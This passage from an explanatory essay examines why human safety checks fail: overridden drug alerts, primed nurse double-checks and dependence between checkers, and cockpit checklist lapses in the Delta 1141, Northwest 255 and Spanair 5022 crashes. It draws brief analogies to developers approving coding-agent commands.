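Separating good overrides from bad ones requires checking the patients' records. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, did this for drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts and overrode the rest. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. If the same split held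 for all the overrides, clinicians wrongly overrode about one alert in five, but this is only a rough guess because the sample came from the heaviest overriders.

Some of the overrides that looked appropriate also depended on follow-up that never happened. In 121 cases the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but according to the records, only 43 of those patients got that monitoring.

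In a study closer to the UCSF case, summarised by PSNet, investigators reviewed every antibiotic prescription with an overridden alert. Overrides were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases the overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. The investigators then used the same data to remove some useless alerts. This is a good use of override records because it shows which alerts people are right to ignore and which are harmful to ignore.

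Clinicians are less likely to accept an alert when they get more of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians might be too overloaded to pick out the informative alerts, or they might become desensitised to an alert they keep seeing. For reminders about recommended care, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders for the same patient rose.

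But clinicians with more work overall were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, as it would have if clinicians were becoming desensitised. Research on bedside alarms found something similar: nurses seemed to adjust their responses to how useful an alarm was, more than they stopped noticing it. A repeated reminder contains little new information, so a clinician who skips it misses little. The 30% figure is for reminders, though, and clinicians may treat a warning about a dangerous dose differently.

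Staff can also ignore a correct alert because it appears at the wrong time. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart with a specific goal, and updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that moment.

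### Hard stops and tiered alerts

UCSF fired nobody over the overdose. Seegert reports that the hospital changed its record system and internal processes, but doesn't list the changes. Wachter argued for a culture in which anyone who is unsure can stop the process without repercussions. That might have helped the nurse, who had a doubt and didn't act on it, but it would not have helped the resident or the pharmacist, who had no doubts.

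A hard stop, an alert that the clinician can't override, would have worked without anyone doubting the dose. It would also have carried very little risk for a dose 39 times too large, because almost no patient could need that much. Hard stops are much riskier for warnings that have legitimate exceptions.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in Septra. The alert worked well by the trial's main measure, with clinicians dropping the second drug after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed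 the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. Counting blocked orders would not have revealed these delays.

Tiered alerts reserve the strongest interruption for the worst dangers. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions, only one of which sorted its alerts by severity. Clinicians there accepted all of the most severe alerts because these were hard stops that they could not override. Clinicians at the other hospital accepted 34%. The moderate alerts are a fairer test, since clinicians could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% of these with tiers and 10% without, though other differences between the hospitals could explain part of that gap.

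Some hospitals make an override slower instead of impossible. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied a Japanese hospital where physicians had to enter a password to override an alert. At a hospital in Jeddah, the most severe alerts appear in red and require a reason for the override, according to *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (2022). The evidence for such designs is still thin. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) finds that tiered alerts and required reasons have each proved feasible in single-site studies.

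Requiring a reason also doesn't guarantee that the clinician has checked anything. In the primary care study, Slight and colleagues found that some clinicians justified overriding an alert by saying the patient had already taken the two drugs together, though nothing in the patient's record confirmed it.

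## Double-checks by two nurses

A second nurse who looked up the boy's usual dose of Septra could have stopped the overdose at UCSF. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a dose before the patient gets it, especially for children and for high-risk drugs. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea from engineering, where it is called redundancy. It then spread worldwide, although nobody had tested on real wards whether it reduced errors. Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health systems research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, has since led two studies that provide much of the missing evidence.

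### From an independent check to a primed one

Suppose a doctor orders an intravenous antibiotic for a child at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. The child weighs 16 kg, so the dose is 240 mg. Once mixed, the drug contains 50 mg per millilitre, so the first nurse should draw up 4.8 ml. The nurse then asks a colleague for a check without naming the drug, the dose or the volume. In a proper independent check, the colleague would:

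1. read the doctor's order and see when the child last had the drug;
2. look up the child's weight and work out the dose, 240 mg;
3. read the vial to confirm the drug, its strength and the fluid used to mix it;
4. calculate the volume, 4.8 ml;
5. compare that answer with the amount in the syringe;
6. confirm that this is the right child.

On a busy ward, the first nurse is more likely to hold up the syringe and say, "240 milligrams, so 4.8 mils." The colleague looks at the syringe, sees 4.8 ml and signs. This is a primed check, and it works well enough if the first nurse has only drawn up the wrong amount. But if the first nurse had misread the child's weight as 26 kg, they would announce 390 mg and 7.8 ml. The colleague would find 7.8 ml in the syringe and could even confirm that 390 divided by 50 is 7.8, yet the child would get more than one and a half times the right dose. To catch the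 error, the colleague would have to look up the weight, and the announcement makes that step easy to skip.

The layout of a ward encourages this shortcut. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes 230 hours of observation on three children's wards in the north of England. The rooms meant for preparing medicines were small, and in one a computer on a trolley took up one person's space, leaving too little room for two nurses to work together. Nurses prepared most medicines at the nurses' station instead, where device alarms, doorbells and questions from parents interrupted them. A nurse who has just pulled a colleague away from another task will naturally try to save the colleague time by saying what needs checking.

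Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found several other reasons why nurses skip or weaken these checks. Sometimes no second nurse is available, the workload is too heavy, or the nurses think the drug is low-risk. They also warn that a record of a completed double-check doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently.

Approval prompts for coding agents often prime the developer too, because they include a description of what the command is supposed to do, such as "Run the test suite."

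### 5,140 doses in a Sydney hospital

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. These nurses made up more than 95% of the nursing staff on those wards. The observers, who had trained as nurses or pharmacists, recorded what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it, but couldn't see the patients' charts. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the charts to find errors.

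The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for most medicines. Its detailed instructions included a flow chart and a rule that nurses should not share information about the medicine before or during the check. The observers classified a check as primed if the first nurse revealed a detail at even one step.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
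| Independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

The error rates look alarming partly because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's own rules, except doses given at the wrong time. The odds of an error are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't. An odds ratio below 1 means double-checked doses had lower odds of an error, after the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and setting.

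For required checks, the odds ratio of 0.89 slightly favours double-checking, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If 71 of every 100 doses contain an error without a double-check, this ratio would reduce that to about 69, with a 95% interval of about 61 to 75. The result is evidence against a large benefit, but a modest one is still possible.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Only 231 doses lacked a full double-check, and the researchers counted partial checks among these. Nurses may have skipped the check mostly for doses they found easy, which would make skipping it look safer than it is. But being observed probably made nurses follow the policy more closely, so checks may be worse on an ordinary day.

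These results are consistent with priming as the explanation, but 36 independent checks were too few to compare with the primed ones. The team acknowledged in 2020 that it couldn't tell whether independent checks work, although Westbrook wrote in 2026 that the results confirmed the danger of priming.

A perfectly independent check would also miss errors that happen after it. If the check ends when the syringe is ready, it can't catch mistakes made while giving the drug, such as setting an infusion pump to the wrong rate. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, these were only 3% of the mistakes researchers observed, but a third of those that contributed most to clinically significant errors.

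The same simulations included 29 errors that the double-check could have caught, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, they didn't check that step. Checking more independently might have helped in the first 14 cases, but catching the other 15 errors would have required a more complete check.

Even primed checks take a lot of time. In Sydney the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each one, not including the time spent finding that nurse. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and second checks used about 133 hours of nursing time daily, or roughly 17 eight-hour shifts. The team estimated the cost at A$2.7 million a year.

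### Why optional checks went with fewer errors

When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and those doses had fewer errors. The difference was mainly in wrong-dose errors, which occurred 17.3 times per 100 administrations with a double-check and 29.0 times without one. Less priming can't explain why optional checks seemed to work better than required ones, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent.

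Westbrook's team suggests that nurses ask for an optional check when, in their clinical judgement, they need one. A nurse who is unsure about a calculation can ask a colleague about it, which gives the colleague a reason to look carefully. When every dose must be checked, the colleague has no reason to think that this dose is more likely to be wrong than the ones before it.

Selection could also explain the result. Nurses were more likely to choose a double-check when they weren't multitasking, and after six in the evening. A nurse with time to find a colleague also has more time to prepare the dose properly, and might have made fewer errors anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and time of day, but these are only rough measures of how rushed someone is.

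Selection could also have made the benefit look smaller than it is. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for optional checks. If they asked mainly about the doses they found hardest, the checked doses would have contained more errors to begin with.

It isn't clear that optional checks work better. The intervals for the two odds ratios overlap heavily, and a rough test using the published figures suggests that a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time if optional and required checks were equally effective. The optional checks were also for lower-risk medicines, such as creams, vitamins and inhaled drugs, so the second nurse may have had an easier job.

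### A trial of truly independent checks

Earlier research could not settle whether independence helps, because most studies did not report on it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies of double-checking, of which only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Only three of the 13 studies were of good quality. Of those, one linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only how often nurses did the checks.

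The review found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, an article in a patient safety magazine, objects that all seven studies that tested for a link found fewer errors with a double-check. The objection is reasonable because, although several of those differences could individually be due to chance, all seven studies would favour double-checking only about once in 128 times if it had no effect. But weak studies can share a bias that pushes all their results in the same direction.

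One of the better studies, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), was a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check caught a planted dosing error, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. In some pairs, the first nurse had a doubt and the second wrongly reassured them.

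Westbrook's team then ran a randomised trial, published in March 2026, in which nurses had to make their double-checks independently. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 opportunities to catch a planted error.

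| Nurses' experience | Caught with single checks | Caught with independent double-checks | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01–1.21) |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86–1.11) |

The ratios compare catch rates, so a ratio above 1 means that nurses caught a larger share of errors with double-checks. Experienced nurses missed 17.5% of errors with double-checks and 36.8% without them. Early-career nurses did slightly worse with double-checks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They caught more errors than experienced nurses when checking alone, so they had less room to improve.

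Catch rates may be lower on a real ward, because the trial had more than one planted error for every two doses and nurses in a simulation know that someone is watching them. Double-checks also added about five minutes to each set of medicines. According to Westbrook, nurses overwhelmingly reported that independent double-checks were not feasible on busy wards.

The researchers also used the trial to measure social loafing, by comparing how many errors nurses caught when checking alone with how many they caught as the first of two checkers. If nurses make the same effort in both roles, the two figures should be about equal, because the second nurse's catches don't count towards the first nurse's score. Early-career nurses had a 26% higher catch rate alone than as first checkers. They caught 73.0% of errors alone, which implies about 58% as first checkers.

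Westbrook reports that nurses overall were 10% less likely to catch errors when working in pairs. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the two nurses in a pair together caught a higher share of errors than nurses working alone.

Westbrook interprets the drop as a subconscious reduction in effort. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate this from other reasons a first checker might perform worse. Some nurses may have deliberately relied on their colleague, and others may have lost concentration because the double-check procedure had more steps. The comparison also leaves out second checkers, who had their own reason to relax.

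### How often two checkers miss the same error

Even if neither nurse loafs, both may tend to miss the same errors. Nuclear safety analysts have a standard way to estimate this dependence. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; final edition 1983) defines five levels of it, from zero to complete.

The formulas below give *d*, the second checker's miss rate on errors the first checker missed. *N* is the second checker's ordinary miss rate. The last column shows the share of errors two checkers would catch together if each ordinarily missed 33.7%, as nurses checking alone did in the trial.

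| Dependence | Formula for *d* | *d* if *N* is 1% | *d* if *N* is 33.7% | Caught by the pair if *N* is 33.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1.0% | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6.0% | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15.1% | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 66.3% |

Each of the three middle formulas is a weighted average. At low dependence, the second checker in effect automatically repeats the first one's miss in one case out of 20 and works independently in the other 19. The share of automatic repeats rises to one case in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. Dependence therefore raises the miss rate by the largest factor for very good checkers. If a checker ordinarily misses only 1% of errors, even low dependence makes that checker six times as likely to miss an error that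 the first checker missed.

Analysts have to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with someone checking their own tax return. If the person adds a column of figures again in the same order, dependence is high. If they add from the bottom up, it is low, but they may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If they wait a day and start afresh, their arithmetic will be practically independent of the first attempt. But if they misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, they will probably misunderstand it again.

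Swain and Guttmann consider zero dependence between two people very unusual. They expect dependence to rise when tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two nurses from the same ward who check one syringe within minutes of each other fit that description well.

The 2026 trial and the handbook can be combined to estimate the level of dependence between nurses, though the calculation is approximate and appears in neither source. Nurses who checked alone missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' misses were unrelated, a pair would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%, and catch 88.6%. The pairs in the trial caught 77.7% and missed 22.3%. The second nurse therefore missed 22.3/33.7, or about 66%, of what the first nurse missed, which is close to the handbook's 67% for high dependence.

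Out of 1,000 errors, the first nurse would miss 337. The second nurse would catch only 114 of those, compared with 223 if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. The second nurse would therefore miss about 66% of the errors the first had missed, but this estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval for the pairs' catch rate alone would allow anything from about 54% to 80%.

This is a lot of dependence between nurses who were not supposed to share information. One likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to notice.

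Loafing is another explanation. The calculation assumes that the first nurse in a pair catches as many errors as a nurse working alone, but the trial's results suggest otherwise. If first checkers caught 10% fewer errors, they would catch about 60% of all errors. The second nurse would then have missed about 55% of the remaining 40%, a rate between those expected under moderate and high dependence.

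Loafing alone could produce the same total, but the share of errors the first nurse catches would have to fall from 66% to 34%. The trial found a much smaller drop, so dependence probably explains a good part of the shortfall.

Early-career nurses caught 67.0% of errors with double-checks and 73.0% without. Dependence alone can't explain this drop, because even a completely dependent pair would catch as many errors as one nurse. If the drop isn't just chance, something must have made the individual nurses worse at checking, as loafing would. For experienced nurses, the same calculation implies that the second nurse missed about 48% of the errors the first missed, which is close to moderate dependence.

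The five levels are approximations. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that they based much of their handbook on expert judgement, and they told analysts to use real data whenever they had it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since published a method in which analysts identify how one failure changes the circumstances of the next task, then recalculate the chance of failing that task.

Whaley and Kelly (2012) also focus on causes in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which they wrote for analysts who use a simplified method with the same five levels. They attribute dependence mainly to a mistaken understanding that persists from one task to the next. A different crew or a long delay may not correct it, because people in the same organisation can share it. New information is more likely to correct it, unless people explain that information away.

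A nurse who looks up the child's weight in the record could catch the misreading, while a third or fourth nurse who only hears "390 milligrams" will probably add very little. Verification rules at nuclear plants try to ensure that the second person checks the source independently. The same reasoning applies when a person and an automated reviewer both check an agent's command, because the second check will probably add little if it relies on the same information as the first.

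### Required checks or nurses' own judgement

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. In support, Westbrook cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped required checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This is reassuring, but a study of this size could easily miss a small increase in deaths.

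*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* describes a similar change at a cancer centre in Singapore, where staff feared that double-checking had become a "ritualistic chant". The centre first tried to make the checks independent again and failed. After it ended the requirement, staff reported four errors a year, down from between six and eight. But these counts include only errors that staff noticed and reported, so they would also fall if second checkers found fewer errors.

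Zhao and colleagues would require double-checks only in higher-risk situations and give nurses the staff, space and technology to do them properly. PSQH also favours selective double-checks. These proposals and Westbrook's would all lead to far fewer checks, but they differ on whether a policy or the nurse should decide which doses to double-check.

Letting nurses decide when to ask for a double-check works only if they doubt the doses that need checking and feel able to ask. The nurse at UCSF had a doubt but didn't ask.

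Westbrook's two studies are also in some tension. In the Sydney study, the least experienced nurses were the most likely to ask for an optional check, but in the trial, early-career nurses gained nothing from double-checks. Both results could hold if inexperienced nurses get more help from asking an experienced colleague a specific question than from going through a compulsory procedure. Neither study tested this directly.

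Requiring fewer double-checks would at least give nurses more time to do each one independently. If the Sydney hospital required a double-check for one dose in ten, at 6.4 minutes each, second checks would take about 19 hours of nursing time a day instead of 133. Even if each check took twice as long because the second nurse actually started from the child's chart, the total would be under 40 hours.

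## Cockpit challenge-and-response checklists

When two nurses double-check something, often one announces an answer and the other agrees. Airline crews follow a stricter script called challenge-and-response, in which one crew member reads an item aloud and another verifies it and answers. Both have set words to say and particular instruments to look at, but crews can still say the words without checking anything.

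### Setting and checking the flaps

Flaps are panels that extend from the back edge of a wing, and slats extend from the front edge. Both add lift at low speed, and an airliner that takes off without them may barely climb. On a Boeing 727, which had a crew of three, the check before takeoff went roughly like this:

1. A pilot moves the flap lever to the setting for this takeoff.
2. Later, the second officer (the flight engineer) reads "Flaps" from the checklist.
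3. The first officer looks at the lever, at a dial that shows where the flaps are, and at a light that shows whether the slats have extended.
4. The first officer answers with those three readings, for example "fifteen, fifteen, green light".
5. The second officer goes on to the next item only if the answer is right.

In a two-pilot cockpit, the monitoring pilot usually reads the checklist items and the flying pilot answers. The monitoring pilot is also supposed to look at each item. Checking the flaps means looking at the dial as well as the lever, because the lever shows only the setting the crew selected. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, mention a captain who looked at the flap lever and touched it but never looked at the dial.

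*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, contrasts challenge-and-response with a do-list, which directs the crew's actions. With a do-list, a pilot sets the flaps only when a colleague reads out the item. If the reader skips that line, nobody sets the flaps, and nothing later on the list shows the mistake. With challenge-and-response, the pilots have already set the controls from memory, in a fixed sweep around the panels called a flow. The checklist then verifies the most important settings, so a skipped line does harm only if the pilots also missed that item or set it wrongly during the flow.

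Challenge-and-response therefore offers two protections, a second look at each item and a second person checking it. Both can be lost while the spoken exchange sounds the same. A pilot who answers from memory of moving the lever will repeat any mistake made in the flow, and a reader who doesn't look up from the card has only that answer to rely on.

### How crews shortened the checklist

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one US airline on 72 flights totaling about 140 hours, without telling them exactly what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. They describe most habits without counting them, so the study can't show how common those habits were.

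Some crews ran the checklist from memory. At night, some pilots took out the card but left the light off. Others touched the card without removing it from its slot, then recited the items. Some pilots who did read the card never looked up to check that their colleague's answer was right. The pilot flying often answered the challenge immediately, especially during the approach to landing, when there was the most to do.

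Crews also merged items, with one pilot calling several challenges together and the other replying with a string of answers. When a list was long, some pilots set the switches as they read it, which turned the check into a do-list.

Several pilots who answered without looking had added their own safeguard of going back to look at all the items after the last answer. They seem to have known that their official check was weak, but the extra look depended on having time and not being interrupted.

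Pilots can also look at a control and see what they expect to see. Many of those interviewed said they had at some time looked at an item in the wrong position, seen it as correct and answered as if it were. Nearly all said the procedure often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song".

One pilot's report to NASA's incident database shows how strong habit can be. On a hot day with a full load, both pilots agreed that they needed flap setting 5 instead of the usual 1. They then set the flaps to 1 and confirmed 1 on the checklist. The reporting pilot noticed halfway down the runway and moved the lever. The checklist answer had matched the lever, but the crew needed to compare it with their own calculation, much as the nurse at UCSF needed to compare the tablets with something other than the order.

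### Delta 1141: an answer in under a second

Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed just after takeoff from Dallas–Fort Worth on August 31, 1988. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the crash killed 14 of the 108 people aboard and that investigators found the flaps and the flap lever in the retracted position. Yet on the cockpit recording, the second officer says "flaps" and the first officer gives the proper answer, "fifteen, fifteen, green light".

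The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, measured the time between checklist challenges and answers on the recording. Degani and Wiener report that it was less than a second, which is too short to read a lever, a dial and a light. The first officer can't have read them correctly just beforehand either, since the flaps were not at 15. The words must have come from memory or expectation.

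The pilots chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff, in violation of federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). They believed they were fourth in line when they began to start the third engine, but within 15 seconds the controller cleared them onto the runway. Delta's checklist put the flaps after this delayed engine start, so the crew reached the item just as they began to rush, and the NTSB could hear the difference in how they ran the list.

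Poor crew discipline and the order of the checklist are both plausible explanations. The crew would have reached an earlier flaps item at a calmer moment, but a first officer who answers by habit could have done so then too.

The takeoff warning system should have alerted the crew as the plane accelerated, but it failed. The pilots reported a normal takeoff roll with no warning lights, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989).

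Response time can show that a pilot didn't check an item carefully, even when nobody knows whether the item was right, because a very quick answer leaves no time for a careful look. A slow answer doesn't show that the pilot looked carefully, since the pilot may only have been busy. Similarly, a developer who approves a long command half a second after it appears could not have read it carefully.

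### Northwest 255 and Spanair 5022: a checklist and a warning both fail

A year earlier, on August 16, 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 had crashed after takeoff from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. The crash killed 154 people on the plane and two on the ground, and a four-year-old was the only survivor aboard. The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to make sure that the flaps and slats were extended. The Delta crew, by contrast, answered the flap item on their checklist but didn't check it.

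Northwest crews usually finished that checklist within a minute or two of starting to taxi. This crew was busy with new weather information and runway data, and by the time they had dealt with those, the plane had passed the part of the airport where pilots normally remembered to begin the list. The NTSB also speculated that the first officer had put off setting the flaps because a change of runway might require a different setting.

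The division of roles had broken down as well. The captain was supposed to call for each checklist by name, and the first officer was supposed to ask if the captain forgot. After the engines started, the captain called for none of the remaining checklists. The first officer began reading items without asking, and also carried out items that required the captain's response. This left the first officer with too much to do and nobody to check the work.

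The plane had a system to catch this error. It should have sounded a horn and then a recorded voice naming the part that was wrong, such as "flaps", according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*. But the system had no electrical power, and investigators could not determine why. It had apparently worked earlier that day. A pilot riding in the cockpit reported hearing "flaps, flaps" as the plane taxied in at Saginaw, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989).

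The warning unit also had a fault light that stayed on if the unit detected an internal failure. According to a separate NTSB letter (1988), the light was not latched on when investigators recovered the unit. A loss of external power would explain this. The crew would hear no warning whether the system was dead or the plane was correctly prepared.

On August 20, 2008, Spanair Flight 5022 took off from Madrid without its flaps set, and again the warning did not sound. The crash killed 154 people. Spanish investigators found that the crew had missed several opportunities to set or check the flaps. After a delay for a technical fault, the captain cut off one checklist just before the flaps item, an interruption similar to the one at Detroit. During the final checklist, the first officer called out the planned flap setting, a recited answer like the one at Dallas. The investigators concluded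 that this was not a real check of the instruments.

Such crashes are rare because they require both the checklist and the warning to fail. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) refers to numerous reports of crews who abandoned a takeoff because of a warning that critical controls were not set properly. Checklists therefore fail more often than the accident record suggests.

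The warning systems led to a dispute over how long checklists should be. Boeing left items off its 757 checklist if the plane's alerting system already covered them. Some airlines kept those items anyway, and opponents of relying on automation cited the failed warnings at Detroit and Dallas. One airline's 757 checklist had 13 items to complete before takeoff, and another's had 50. The accidents are a good reason to keep the flaps on the list even when a warning covers them, but a much weaker reason to keep dozens of minor items.

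### Advice on length, order, wording and interruptions

One airline's checklist for a short-haul jet had 81 items before takeoff, and its pilots raised concerns about poor checklist discipline. Degani and Wiener suggest dividing long lists into smaller groups, each covering one system. But short lists are easier to memorise. Degani observed six 757 crews at an airline that used a minimal checklist for that aircraft, and two of them skipped the checklists for the flight itself on one leg. In both cases the captain was the monitoring pilot, and the first officer did not comment.

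They recommend putting the most critical items first, because an interruption becomes more likely as the list goes on. Crews should finish the taxi checklist near the gate, well away from active runways. The checklist before takeoff should repeat a few vital settings that could change, such as flaps. This would have given the Northwest crew another chance to check the flaps, provided they ran that later checklist.

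They also want pilots to answer with the actual reading instead of "set" or "checked". In one incident, a crew left the previous landing's speeds on their instruments and answered "checked and set" before takeoff. Saying the numbers might have exposed the mistake. But the Delta first officer answered with numbers, and they were wrong. Specific wording helps most when the right answer varies from flight to flight, because pilots can learn to recite an answer that is usually the same.

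Interruptions are hard to handle with a paper card because it doesn't mark the crew's place. Some airlines told pilots to say "hold" and name the item where they stopped, but the pilots interviewed said they rarely did. Another airline required crews to restart the list, which is realistic only if the list is short. Some pilots marked their place with their left thumb.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook for nuclear plants estimates that a person omits about 1% of the items on a list without check-off marks and 0.3% with them. If omissions are independent, the chance of missing at least one item on a 50-item list is about 39% without marks and 14% with them. Pilots may do better or worse, but marking one's place is clearly worthwhile. Electronic checklists on newer planes mark it automatically, and some can sense whether certain items are set.

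### What crews missed on 60 flights

Key Dismukes, a NASA scientist, and Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, studied how well checklists and monitoring worked on ordinary flights. Berman rode in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from written procedure he saw, however small, and whether anyone caught and corrected it.

| Type of deviation | Total | Average per flight (range) | Caught |
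|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | 194 | 3.2 (0–13) | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6.5 (1–18) | 6% |
| Operating the plane | 314 | 5.2 (0–21) | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 (1–38) | 18% |

The checklist problems closely resembled those of 1990. In 48 cases, pilots skipped all or part of the flow and set the controls as they read the list. In 43, they answered without looking properly or gave a wrong answer. They left out or only partly completed an item 42 times, began a checklist at a bad moment 31 times, recited one from memory 17 times and failed to call for one 13 times.

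*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who answered "Closed" to "Doors?" while looking down at a flight bag. The rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. On another flight, a captain looked straight at a switch that was off and answered "On".

One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses per flight, so 3.2 deviations would be about 1.6% of them. Each step can go wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman think the rate per opportunity was probably well below 1%. Many deviations were trivial. The most common was failing to announce in time that the plane was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, which an automatic chime also signalled. Crews still caught only 22% of the deviations that weren't late or missing callouts.

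Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could test how consistent his records were. Pilots may also have noticed deviations and sensibly let them pass. Other researchers found higher catch rates, 36% in an earlier study of airline flights and 63% in a simulator, but they probably recorded fewer minor deviations.

Crews caught 32 of 62 mistakes in setting up the plane's systems, where errors had visible effects, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A missing check usually leaves nothing for anyone to notice, which is a problem for any system of checks.

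Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on 31 of the flights. About 89% of deviations had no visible result, while 9% put the plane in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly. On one flight, a first officer forgot to set the pressurisation system, and the crew missed the error on two later checklists that covered it. A similar sequence led to the crash of a Helios Airways 737 in 2005. Maintenance staff had apparently left its pressurisation on manual, and the crew missed the setting before the flight and on two checklists. They lost consciousness as the plane climbed, and all 121 people aboard died.

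*Flight Path Monitoring* (Burian, 2016) reports that in an earlier study, published in 1994, the NTSB found inadequate monitoring in 31 of 37 major accidents (84%). The NTSB attributed all of these accidents to crew error. If a colleague catches an error in time, there is usually no accident to study, so we would expect failed monitoring in most of this group. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights.

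Burian also cites better evidence that monitoring matters, from observations of more than 14,000 flights at a major US airline. Flights with poor or marginal monitoring had two to three times as many mismanaged errors as flights with outstanding monitoring. But difficult flights could cause both poor monitoring and more errors, so better monitoring might not remove the whole difference.

### How an omission becomes a habit

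Pilots usually find out at once when they handle the controls badly, for instance from a bounced landing, but when they skip a check, almost always nothing happens because the item was already correct. Dismukes and Berman think this lack of feedback lets pilots' checking erode without their knowing it.

In May 2014, a private Gulfstream jet failed to lift off at Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The crew had not released the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still while it is parked. Pilots are supposed to move the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed the problem. The NTSB found that this crew had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in the plane.

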